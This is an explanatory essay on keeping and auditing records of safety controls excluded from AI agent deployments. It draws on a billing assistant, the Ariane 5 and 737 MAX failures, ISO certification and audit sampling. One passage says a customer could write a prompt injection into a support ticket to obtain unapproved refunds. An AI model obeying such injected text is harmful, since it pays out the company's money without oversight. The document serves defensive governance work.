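Some rules are ambiguous. For example, a standard may require approval before an agent "changes data" but leave unclear whether saving a note counts. In such cases, the safest policy is to apply the control until someone with no stake in the answer has settled the question in writing.

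OpenAI announced what its rule was supposed to mean in the same document that reported on the model, and that meaning exempted it from the safeguard. Even if OpenAI had intended this meaning from the start, outsiders could not tell whether the announcement was a clarification or an excuse. As the Midas Project argued, OpenAI could have avoided much of this problem by correcting the framework before the release.

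The cost of this policy depends heavily on the control. OpenAI's new monitoring runs all the time, so a company that applied something similar because of a doubtful rule would keep paying until it got an answer, and may reasonably want one quickly.

Human approval before changes takes much less staff time, because an employee is needed only when the assistant tries to change something. If the deployer is wrong that this never happens, and the assistant attempts a write on 1% of the 2,000 daily queries, an employee gets 20 requests a day. At a minute each, they would take 20 minutes, and the first would show that the exclusion was false. The deployer still has to build and maintain the approval step, but it can reasonably keep the step in place while it waits for an answer.

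The policy can also backfire, because staff may stop mentioning their doubts if every doubt leads to more work. A deadline helps, such as a rule that the head of information security must answer within ten working days. The answer should then go into the company's written rules so that the next team does not have to interpret the same sentence again.

### Who must be told

Laws and contracts specify some of the people who must be told about an exclusion, such as a regulator or a contracting officer. A customer's contract may also require the control that the deployer wants to leave out. Internal approval is then not enough, because omitting the control would breach the contract even if the deployer's reasoning about the risk were sound.

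The people who can make the exclusion false need to know about it too. For the billing assistant, the most important is the database administrator, who can change the login's rights. The deployer should also tell

- the employees who use the assistant, so that they don't assume someone has checked its changes;
- the team that handles incidents, which needs to know that nothing but the login's rights prevents a write;
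- the owner of any other exclusion that depends on the same fact.

OpenAI's framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. It also lets any employee raise a concern about a possible violation. A deployer can adopt both practices with little effort. An employee who knows how the assistant behaves in practice may be the only person who can see that an approved exclusion is wrong.

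Disclosing exclusions is risky because a list of missing controls would be useful to an attacker. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on cyber safeguards and withheld details that might help attackers. The billing assistant's deployer could likewise tell a customer which controls it has excluded and why, but share the login's name and the test results only with the approver and the auditors.

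With these rules, the record for the approval control gets a few more lines:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed by | Head of billing, 16 November 2026 |
| Tier | Serious but repairable; chosen by the security team |
| Approved by | Head of information security, 20 November 2026 |
| What the approver checked | Read the login's rights again; repeated 10 of the 160 attempted writes, all refused |
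| Unclear points in the rule | Whether a saved note counts as a "change". Treated as a change until the company's written rules settle it. |
| Objections | The database administrator wanted the exclusion to end if anyone else starts using the same login. Added to the review triggers. |
| People told | Database administrator, employees who use the assistant, incident team, owner of the record on undoing changes |

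## Keeping an exclusion valid when the system changes

The head of information security approved the billing assistant's exclusion on 20 November 2026, based on evidence about the assistant as it was a week earlier. The assistant will keep changing, and several kinds of change can make an exclusion false.

| Change | How it could happen | Claim that would become false |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A developer connects a tool that sends letters | "The assistant cannot contact customers." |
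| Wider credentials | An administrator adds the assistant's login to a group that can update tables | "The assistant cannot change the customer database." |
| Stronger model | The supplier replaces the model with a better one | "The model cannot find flaws in our internal network." |
| New data | The company starts to keep bank details in customer accounts | "The assistant handles no bank details." |
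| New users | The company lets customers question the assistant directly | "Only trained staff see the answers." |
| Supplier's update | A new version of the tool server keeps a history of queries | "The tool server stores no customer data." |

New data and new users are easy to overlook because the assistant's software can stay the same. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way, while running software that had worked well on an older rocket.

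### The missing protection on Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

One routine in this software aligned the system before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch sequence was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

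The software converted some numbers to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. A larger number causes an error unless the programmer has added protection. The engineers found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and because they believed these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed.

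This was an exclusion in all but name, and on Ariane 4 it caused no trouble. Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed five times as fast. On its first flight:

1. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit in the backup unit. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason, since it ran the same software.
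3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to break it up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment routine would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The claim was true of Ariane 4, but nobody had properly shown why. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) holds that the analysis was right for Ariane 4's trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board agrees that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. But it found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the engineers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could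 take after lift-off.

Recording the margin as a number would have helped. If the horizontal bias grows in proportion to horizontal speed, the old software needed a margin of more than a factor of five to be safe on Ariane 5. An engineer who read "margin: a factor of three" could have seen the problem at once, but could not have compared "a large margin" with what the new rocket required.

Reviewers were also unlikely to find the reasoning. The source code did not mention it, and the volume of documentation unintentionally obscured it from outsiders. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a tester working from those requirements had no reason to try that trajectory.

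A simulated Ariane 5 flight on the ground would have caught the change. Testers could have fed the unit artificial acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board says this would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident did reproduce it. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified.

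Jézéquel and Meyer instead want programmers to write such limits into the code as conditions that the software can check. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that this would have saved the rocket. The unit's developer did not have Ariane 5's trajectory, so could not have compared the limit with it. The condition Jézéquel and Meyer propose would also have missed the error, because it applies to a number that the software has already converted. Garlington has more confidence in testing the whole system with Ariane 5's data.

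I think Garlington's argument about what would have stopped the launch is stronger, but a tester still needs the written limit to know what to test.

An exclusion likewise needs a stated condition and a person or program that checks the current system against it. The board similarly recommended giving justification documents as much attention as code and keeping the two consistent.

### The 737 MAX and a reassessment that fell short

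Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS shortly after take-off on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four grades. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, notes that this grade meant Boeing did not have to do a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed that MCAS depended on a single sensor. The grade therefore worked like an exclusion. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The furthest it could move the stabiliser at a time roughly quadrupled, from 0.6 degrees (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) to a final limit of 2.5 degrees (KNKT).

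NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigator, reports that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the change and that its grade stayed the same. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered a movement to MCAS's full limit, but KNKT's report contradicts this, finding that the stabiliser never reached 2.5 degrees. The tests imitated only the stabiliser's movement and left out the cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off.

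*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a report by a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments and that its certification plans did not describe the flight control system's extension to lower speeds. AIN (2020), citing a US inspector general's findings, reported that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the change but key certification engineers there did not.

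According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, an FAA spokesman said the MCAS change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. A trigger like this works only if someone has already judged correctly which changes are dangerous. For an exclusion, "any new tool" is a better trigger than "any significant new tool" because the developer adding it does not have to decide whether it matters.

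### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking a safety case against what happens in operation. They do this with safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes an indicator as a measurement compared with a threshold and linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least no longer supported.

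These indicators differ from ordinary performance figures because each is linked to a claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a self-driving car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with how often the car crashes. Similarly, the share of questions the billing assistant answers within five seconds is useful to know but has no bearing on whether the assistant can change a record.

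The exclusion of human approval could have three indicators:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot change a record in the customer database | Changes that the database logs under the assistant's login | One change |
| The login has no write rights | Differences between its rights and the approved list | One difference |
| The assistant's tools reach the database through one login | Tools or credentials that are not on the approved list | One addition |

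The first indicator warns the deployer only after the assistant has changed something. The other two can warn beforehand, so they are more useful, but the deployer needs all three in case the lists miss a change.

An alarm threshold of one suits claims that a system cannot do something, because a single counterexample refutes them. A claim about a rate allows some errors, so its threshold has to account for chance. Suppose the deployer claims that at most one answer in 1,000 misstates a balance. At 2,000 answers a day, that allows two errors a day on average. If errors are independent and the true rate is exactly at this limit, an alarm set at three errors a day would go off on about a third of days, even though the claim holds. The deployer should therefore count errors over a longer period or set the daily threshold higher.

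### A procedure for expiry and review

The deployer can keep an exclusion up to date with five measures:

1. **An expiry date.** The exclusion ends on this date unless the approver renews it on fresh evidence. Twelve months is a reasonable maximum, and exclusions that could cause severe harm should have less.
2. **A list of review triggers.** Each one names an event that somebody can observe, and the person or program that will report it.
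3. **An automatic comparison.** At least once a day, a program compares the running system with the approved record.
4. **Suspension.** If they differ, the control applies again until the approver has examined the difference.
5. **A control that is ready to switch on.** Otherwise suspending the exclusion changes only the paperwork.

For the billing assistant, the program would use the production credentials to request the list of tools, read the login's rights from the database, and collect the code of every stored procedure that the login may run. It would then compare these with the copies that the head of information security approved. The deployer should also run the comparison before each release so that it can stop its own changes before they take effect. Changes by a supplier may show up only in the daily run.

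The comparison misses some changes. A supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name or description, and descriptions do not always match the code in the first place. A list of tools also does not show new users or uses. Comparing Ariane 5's reference software with Ariane 4's would have shown almost no difference, even though the rocket had changed. The deployer therefore needs some triggers that depend on people. For instance, the head of billing could confirm every three months who uses the assistant and for what.

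The assistant should normally keep running while the exclusion is suspended. Ariane 5's reference units shut down after any error because their designers expected random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. But both units ran the same software, and an error in it shut both down. The control that replaces an exclusion can fail in the same way if it relies on the same mistaken fact as the exclusion, such as a false "read-only" label. Requiring approval for every tool that is not on the approved list is safer.

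The deployer should build the approval step in advance, leave it off, and test it every few months on the copy of the database. When a control takes too long to build for this to be worthwhile, the deployer can undo the change instead, for example by disconnecting a new tool until the review is over.

All of this is easier if a program can read the record. NIST publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of formats for writing lists of controls, security plans and assessment results as structured data. A plan can mark a control as "not applicable", and the organisation can add its own properties, such as an expiry date or the login on which an exclusion depends. A program could then find every exclusion that depends on a login as soon as that login's rights change. OSCAL only stores the information, so the deployer still has to write or buy that program. A company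 with 40 exclusions could manage with a well-kept spreadsheet instead.

### The billing assistant gains a refund tool

The deployer sets the approval exclusion to expire on 20 November 2027. On 7 June 2027, a developer connects a tool that lets the assistant issue refunds. The tool calls the company's payment service, which pays the customer and updates the balance in the customer database using the service's own login.

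The claim that no query from the assistant can change a customer record is now false, because the assistant has gained access to the database through another login, which nobody tested. The evidence for the claim is still accurate. The assistant's own login still has no write rights, and the database did refuse all 160 attempted writes.

Only one of the three indicators, the comparison of tools and credentials, detects the change. The database logs no change under the assistant's login because the payment service makes the changes, and the login's rights are the same as before. If the comparison runs overnight, the exclusion is suspended by Tuesday morning, the approval step comes on, and the head of information security gets a message. If 1% of the assistant's 2,000 daily queries lead to a refund, about 20 refunds will have gone out without approval by then. Running the comparison before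 the release would have prevented these unapproved refunds.

The review takes two days and changes most of the record:

| Field | Approved in November 2026 | After the review in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Not applicable to the customer database | Not applicable to the database query tool. Applies to the refund tool; implemented: an employee approves each refund. |
| Exact claim | No query from the assistant can add, alter or delete a record in the customer database | No call to the database query tool can add, alter or delete a record in the customer database |
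| Scope | The assistant as configured on 13 November 2026 | The assistant as configured on 9 June 2027, with the refund tool |
| Evidence | List of tools and credentials, showing one login to the database | New list, showing a second login through the payment service; tests of the first login repeated |
| Defeater: another tool might use a second login | Refuted | True of the refund tool; claim narrowed to the query tool |
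| If the claim is wrong | Staff compare customer records with the last good backup | The same for the query tool. The refund tool has its own entry, because a backup cannot bring back money already paid out. |
| Expiry date | 20 November 2027 | 9 June 2028 |

The decision not to require a way to undo changes depends on the same claim, so the alarm has to suspend that exclusion too. The company now needs a way to cancel or recover a mistaken refund.

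Now suppose nobody had linked the list of tools to the record. The review triggers still include "a new tool or credential", but the developer has never read them. Nothing prompts a review, and the exclusion looks valid until it expires 166 days later. By then the assistant, at 20 refunds a day, has issued about 3,320 that no employee approved. A customer who writes a prompt injection into a support ticket may be able to obtain a refund, and the company has no plan for recovering the money. An auditor who opened the record in October would find a careful argument, real test results and two signatures, but no sign of the new tool.

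### How often to review

Frequent reviews shorten the time an exclusion can be false without anyone knowing, but they take staff time. A full review of the deployer's 40 exclusions takes about 16 hours. If a change that makes an exclusion false is equally likely to happen at any time, it goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between reviews.

| Approach | Staff time a year | Average time before someone notices |
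|---|---|---|
| Review everything once a year | 16 hours | 6 months |
| Review everything every three months | 63 hours | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Review everything every month | 190 hours | 2 weeks |
| Yearly review and a daily comparison | 16 hours, plus 2 hours for each alarm | Half a day for changes the comparison covers, 6 months for the rest |

With ten alarms a year, the last approach takes 36 hours. It takes less time than reviewing everything every three months if there are fewer than about 24 alarms a year, not counting the work of building and maintaining the comparison. It is the best choice for most deployers, with more frequent reviews only for the few exclusions that could cause severe harm or that depend on facts no program can check.

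If there are too many alarms, people will start to dismiss them unread. A supplier that rewords its tool descriptions every week would alone cause 52 a year. The deployer could leave wording changes for a weekly check, but suspend the exclusion at once when the system gains a new tool, credential or right. It should write this rule down in advance and have the approver agree to it, because a busy team will be tempted to class more and more changes as minor.

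Expiry dates can also become a formality. If 40 exclusions expire on the same day, someone will probably renew them all in an afternoon. The deployer can spread the dates over the year, send a reminder a month ahead, and require whoever renews an exclusion to repeat at least one of the original tests. If nobody does, the exclusion should lapse and the control should take effect. For the refund tool's approval step, that takes about 20 minutes of staff time a day. The billing department will notice this and can ask for a review.

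## Auditing a register of exclusions

Suppose nobody has linked the list of tools to the billing assistant's record, and an auditor opens that record on 5 October 2027. By then the assistant has been issuing refunds without approval for 120 days. The auditor could discover this in a few minutes by requesting the list of tools from the running system. Anyone who checks a register of exclusions (the deployer's full set of exclusion records) therefore has to examine the system too, preferably before reading the register.

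### What certification auditors check

A deployer may reply that a certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a standard, has already checked its exclusions. ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets rules for firms that certify against the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 does the same for the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both add to a general standard for certifying management systems (ISO, 2024; ISO, 2025), which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work.

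According to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, auditors still have to consider the boundary of the management system, the risk assessment, and how the organisation's risk decisions, treatment plan and statement of applicability relate to each other. This can expose a bad exclusion. If the billing assistant's risk assessment includes a leak of account data and the statement excludes the outbound filter, the auditor should ask how the organisation treats that risk. But if the person who assessed the risks also believed that a read-only assistant cannot leak anything, both documents will wrongly omit the leak, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

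The Cloud Security Alliance writes that auditors rely mainly on the statement of applicability to understand an organisation's controls. They usually sample only the controls it lists as applicable and implemented, so they may read the justification for excluding a control but are unlikely to test whether the system needs that control.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) requires the audit team to know about AI methods, the relevant law and the client's business, and notes that one person may not have all this knowledge. A deployer's customer can reasonably ask whether anyone on the team knows how to read a database login's permissions. The draft's annex bases audit time on the number of people involved in the organisation's AI work, adjusted for other factors. A few people can run many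 agents, so a short audit may have to cover a lot of them.

The draft also bars a certification body from advising its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. A deployer that wants its exclusions tested before certification therefore has to use its own auditors or hire a different firm.

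### What a certificate does not show

A certificate applies to a stated scope and a particular version of the statement of applicability. MSECB's *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025) covers the management system for AI in the software company SAP and its products, under version 1.5 of the statement, dated 10 March 2026. SAP offers the statement separately, and customers have to read it to find out whether the company excluded any controls.

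A certificate's scope can be narrow. Schellman (2025) certified SAP National Security Services under the security standard, but only for the management system of one cloud environment, and the certificate cites a statement from April 2024. If a supplier shows such a certificate for an agent, the customer should check that the agent is within its scope and compare the statement's date with the date of the agent's latest tools.

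Even an agent within a certificate's scope has not necessarily passed any test. ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC treats product certification as a separate scheme. A certificate is evidence that the deployer has a process for deciding on exclusions and that an outsider reviewed it, but it is weak evidence that any particular exclusion is correct.

Under the 2024 edition of the security rules, the audit report has to state how much of the audit the auditors did remotely and how effective this was, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF MD 29:2024* (2024). TÜV NORD, a certification body, notes that this edition became the only permitted basis for ISO/IEC 27001 certification after 31 March 2026. A customer who cannot get the whole report can at least ask which exclusions the auditors examined and how they checked them.

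### The AI Controls Matrix guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for AI systems. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) give auditors steps for each control, written for companies that build applications on AI models. These companies include the billing assistant's deployer if it built the assistant itself.

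To check exclusions, auditors should find out whether earlier assurance reports covered AI-specific risks and whether significant changes led to new independent assessments. They should inspect configurations and the settings of outside services, and ask for samples of operational records such as access logs, change approvals and tickets for known flaws. For the control on agents' security boundaries, they should request a list of the agents' roles and verify that the company has defined and approved each agent's permitted actions and the interfaces it can reach.

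Such a list records what somebody approved, and the refund tool would not be on it. The auditor has to compare the list with the tools and rights of the running agent.

The guidelines are also arranged by control, so an auditor who works only through the applicable controls skips the steps for the excluded ones. It would be better to carry out at least one step for each excluded control. For example, the control on output validation includes regular simulated attacks meant to make the application produce unsafe output. If the deployer has excluded this control, the results of one simulated attack would help show whether the agent needs it.

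### Six public statements of applicability

Some organisations publish their statements, which gives an idea of what an auditor has to work with. All six below concern the security standard.

The *Statement of Applicability* (2023) of Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, uses the 2013 edition and includes all 114 controls. It gives the reason for each as a mark in one of four columns: legal requirements, contractual obligations, business requirements or risk assessment. Koman's *Statement of Applicability* (2023) for the software company Visma Verzuim includes all 93 controls of the current edition and gives only "Risk Assessment" as the reason for more than 70 of them. An auditor cannot test either kind of entry without the risk assessment behind it.

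The *Statement of Applicability* (2024) from Thomas, a company that sells workplace assessments, also includes all 93 controls. Its reasons are longer but hardly more informative. Thomas gives identical reasons for securing networks and securing network services, which are different controls. For outsourced development, Thomas writes that the control helps ensure security when the company outsources the work, but this doesn't establish whether the company ever does so.

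The next version, Thomas' *Statement of Applicability* (2025), adds a column on how the company carries out each control. This is an improvement because the column contains claims an auditor could refute, for instance that nobody may use live customer data in test environments. DEWR, the Australian government department, also recommends describing how each applicable control works in practice.

The statement from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, includes all 93 controls and contains errors that a careful reader can find from the document alone. It gives the same reason, word for word, for the inventory of assets and the rules for their acceptable use, but the reason fits only the inventory. Deleting information is marked as implemented, but according to the same entry, a team is still developing a plan to roll out its register fully.

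Only two of the six exclude anything. Sophos' *Statement of Applicability*, from a security company, leaves out the control on outsourced development because "Sophos does not outsource development." This is a good reason, since one counterexample would refute it. An auditor could look for payments to software contractors, or for outsiders' accounts in the company's code repositories. (The row also still contains a reason for including the control.)

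ISMS Copilot, a cloud-based company whose staff all work remotely, excludes 14 controls in its *Statement of Applicability (SoA)*. It had not yet had an external audit when it published the statement.

| Statement | Controls | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordnance Survey | 114 | 0 |
| Koman, for Visma Verzuim | 93 | 0 |
| Thomas, 2024 version | 93 | 0 |
| Jisc | 93 | 0 |
| Sophos | 93 | 1 |
| ISMS Copilot | 93 | 14 |

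That makes 15 exclusions in 579 entries, or 2.6%. Their reasons fall into four groups:

| Reason | Exclusions | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no premises or equipment of the relevant kind | 9 | Leases, hardware purchases, a list of the devices that staff use |
| The company has no premises or physical assets, and its provider manages physical security | 4 | The same, plus the provider's current audit report |
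| Nobody has traditional access to a server, and the software runs with restricted permissions | 1 | The access rights and permissions of the running system |
| The company does not outsource development | 1 | Contracts, payments, accounts in code repositories |

All 15 exclusions include a fact that somebody could check, but none cites a test. The four that rely on a provider are inherited controls, since the provider's buildings still need locks. The restricted permissions in the third row are also a control, so that exclusion partly relies on another safeguard.

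Thirteen of ISMS Copilot's exclusions depend on its having no premises or equipment. It excludes the control on protecting equipment because it owns none and treats employees' own devices as out of scope. Yet its entry on user devices describes antivirus software on the chief executive's device and limited enforcement on freelancers' devices. If one of these devices holds customer data, its owner could sell it without wiping it, and the company has also excluded the control on secure disposal. An auditor can find this problem because the statement is specific, and would have much more trouble finding a similar one in a table that contains only "Risk Assessment".

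The six statements show that a lack of exclusions is not a sign of careful work, although six statements that organisations chose to publish are not a representative sample. Marking a control "applicable" takes no more effort than excluding it and may attract fewer questions.

### Evidence from "comply or explain"

Researchers have studied written explanations for not following a rule for much longer in corporate governance. The UK Corporate Governance Code says how the board of a listed company should work. For instance, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive. A company may depart from a provision if it explains why, an approach called "comply or explain".

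*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. The European Commission's green paper *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) cites a study of several member states in which companies failed to explain their departures sufficiently in more than 60% of cases.

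In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) found signs that investors tolerated departures from the corporate governance code by companies whose shares were doing well, and doubted that investors gave much weight to the companies' explanations. Accepting a departure because the shares are doing well is the same mistake as assuming that an agent is safe because it has had no incidents.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code because of genuine circumstances outperformed all others. This does not prove that departing helped, since good managers may be better at both running a company and explaining their decisions. It is still a reason for auditors not to treat every exclusion as a fault.

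The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the British code, asks companies that depart from it to set out the background, give a clear rationale and explain the impact of what they did instead. If the departure is temporary, they should also state when they expect to comply. An exclusion record needs much the same information, along with supporting evidence.

The comparison is imperfect because a company that departs from the code is usually choosing a different arrangement, which is closer to a compensating control or an accepted risk than to a claim that no risk exists. Its explanation is also public and read by people with money at stake, whereas most registers of exclusions are private. If public explanations are often empty, private ones are unlikely to be better unless somebody tests them. Exclusions are easier to test, though, because an auditor can try to write to a database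 but cannot run an experiment to find out whether a board works well when one person is both chair and chief executive. The governance studies do not estimate how many exclusions for AI agents are false.

### An audit that starts from the system

An auditor can check the register in six steps:

1. List what the running system can do, including its tools, logins, network connections, data and users.
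2. Write down the harms that these make possible and the controls that would treat them.
3. Compare that list with the register and the statement of applicability.
4. Repeat at least one test for each exclusion selected for checking.
5. Look for patterns across exclusions and for incidents that contradict them.
6. Grade the findings.

The order matters because a well-written record influences what an auditor looks for. An auditor who first reads that the assistant "cannot change any record in the customer database" is likely to look for evidence about the database login, and will find plenty. If the auditor has just seen a refund tool in the list, they will ask who approves the refunds.

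The third step can also uncover exclusions that nobody recorded. A company-wide statement may list data leakage prevention as applicable and implemented because the company monitors its employees' email and laptops. If an agent's requests leave from its supplier's computers, this monitoring does not cover them, so the agent lacks the control even though the company never excluded it. The auditor should therefore ask whether each important control marked "implemented" covers this agent, and have somebody demonstrate that it does.

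For the fourth step, the best test is one that would fail if the claim were false. One attempted write to the copy of the customer database, or one attempted connection to an outside server, is enough. The auditor should choose the test without asking the deployer, and should either run it or watch it being run. At 15 minutes each, 40 tests take ten hours. This is not an unusual demand, since the payment card industry already requires assessors to test every "not applicable" answer.

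The security standard's annex calls for auditors and managers to plan and agree on tests of systems in use. They can agree on the time, environment and limits of the tests without the auditor revealing which exclusions are in the sample. If the deployer knew which exclusions were in the sample, it might tidy up just those records.

### Warning signs across the register

Some faults are visible only when the auditor compares several entries:

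- The same sentence justifies controls with different purposes.
- The reason mentions a provider or another safeguard, but the status is "not applicable".
- Two exclusions rely on each other.
- The evidence is a policy, a product description or a tool's "read-only" label.
- One person approved dozens of exclusions on the same afternoon.
- The wording has stayed the same through several renewals, although the system has changed.

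The same reason can justify more than one exclusion. ISMS Copilot gives "No on-premises infrastructure" as the reason for excluding controls on both power supplies and cabling, and if true, it justifies both. But if "the agent is read-only" is the reason given for excluding human approval, outbound filtering and spending limits, somebody probably pasted it, because it is irrelevant to the last two.

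The auditor should next group the exclusions by the facts they depend on. Forty exclusions might depend on only 12 facts, such as the access rights of one login or the absence of an internet connection. Testing the 12 facts may be quicker than testing the exclusions one by one, though the auditor still has to check that each fact justifies every exclusion that relies on it. Grouping also shows how many exclusions rely on each fact. If nine rely on one firewall rule, the auditor should test that rule more thoroughly than any single exclusion would seem to require.

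Incidents are the easiest source of counterexamples. The auditor can search the database log for changes made under the assistant's login and the firewall log for blocked connections, then ask the help desk about customer complaints. The finance team may know about refunds that nobody can explain. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute an exclusion, however good the original tests were. Finding none is much weaker evidence, since people can overlook incidents in their own records, as Anthropic did in its first review of its cybersecurity evaluations.

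### How many exclusions to check

Auditors often have time for only a sample. Suppose 4 of the deployer's 40 exclusions are unsound and the auditor picks 10 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

With a sample of 20, it falls to about 5%. A single unsound exclusion is much harder to find.

| Exclusions checked | Chance of missing all 4 unsound ones | Chance of missing a single unsound one |
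|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 88% |
| 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

A clean sample of 10 is poor evidence that the whole register is sound. Even if 9 of the 40 exclusions were unsound, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of seeing none of them.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every unsound exclusion in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding none of the four in a sample of 20 rises from 5% to 12%. An auditor who reads justifications without testing anything may recognise far fewer, and a larger sample only partly makes up for this.

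Random sampling also gives every exclusion the same chance of being checked, even though a false exclusion about wireless equipment matters far less than one about leaking 100,000 accounts. The auditor should check every exclusion that could cause severe harm if it were wrong, and sample the rest. Suppose 5 of the 40 exclusions are in this group, and one of them is unsound, along with three of the other 35. A random sample of 20 misses the severe one half the time. Checking all 5 and a random 15 of the others always includes it. This is the better method even though it raises the chance of missing all three of the less harmful ones from 12% to 17%.

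Sampling saves little time for a register of this size, though. Reviewing all 40 exclusions takes about 16 hours. Reviewing the 5 severe ones and a sample of 15 others still takes 12.5 hours, because the severe ones take up most of the time. With another 3.5 hours, the auditor can review the rest and avoid the risk that the sample misses a faulty exclusion.

Sampling makes more sense with several hundred exclusions. If 40 of 400 are unsound, a random sample of 30 misses all of them only about 4% of the time. An auditor can use such a sample to discover that a register has a problem, but not to find every bad entry. Once the auditor finds one, the next step is to check every exclusion with the same reason, underlying fact or proposer, since the same mistake probably affected those too.

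The auditor should decide which exclusions are severe instead of accepting the deployer's tiers, because an exclusion that the deployer has wrongly rated as minor may be left out of both the full check and the sample.

### Grading the findings

An audit may find that an exclusion is false, or that it is true but badly documented. These findings differ in urgency, so a report that lists both as "exceptions" does not help the deployer decide what to fix first.

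| Finding | Example | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the harm could be severe | The agent can send customer accounts to any website | Apply the control at once, or switch off the function until it is ready |
| False, with limited harm | The assistant can change the date of a customer's last contact | Apply the control or remove the capability by an agreed date |
| Untested | Nobody has tried to connect to the internet from the assistant's machine | Change the status to "not tested" and keep the control in force until somebody has |
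| Wrong status | The cloud provider's filter covers the risk | Record an inherited control and get evidence that it works |
| True but poorly recorded | The test results have no date | Complete the record |

The third finding will probably cause the most argument, because the deployer may be right about the system and feel penalized over paperwork. Running the test usually settles the dispute faster than arguing about the grade.

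By the audit of 5 October, the assistant has issued about 2,400 refunds without approval. The first row is the safer choice for this case, because anyone who writes a support ticket may be able to trigger a refund and the company has no limit on the total. The auditor would normally use the second row, since each refund is small and the company can recover some of the money. The deployer should switch off the refund tool that day, and the auditor should reopen the linked exclusion of the ability to undo changes.

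The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that every finding has a remediation plan with an owner, a status and evidence of completion, and that somebody verifies the fix after it goes live. For the refund tool, that means requesting a refund in a test environment configured like the live one and checking whether the assistant waits for an employee. The auditor should also find out why the daily comparison never reported the tool, because if nobody fixes that, the next new tool will go unnoticed.
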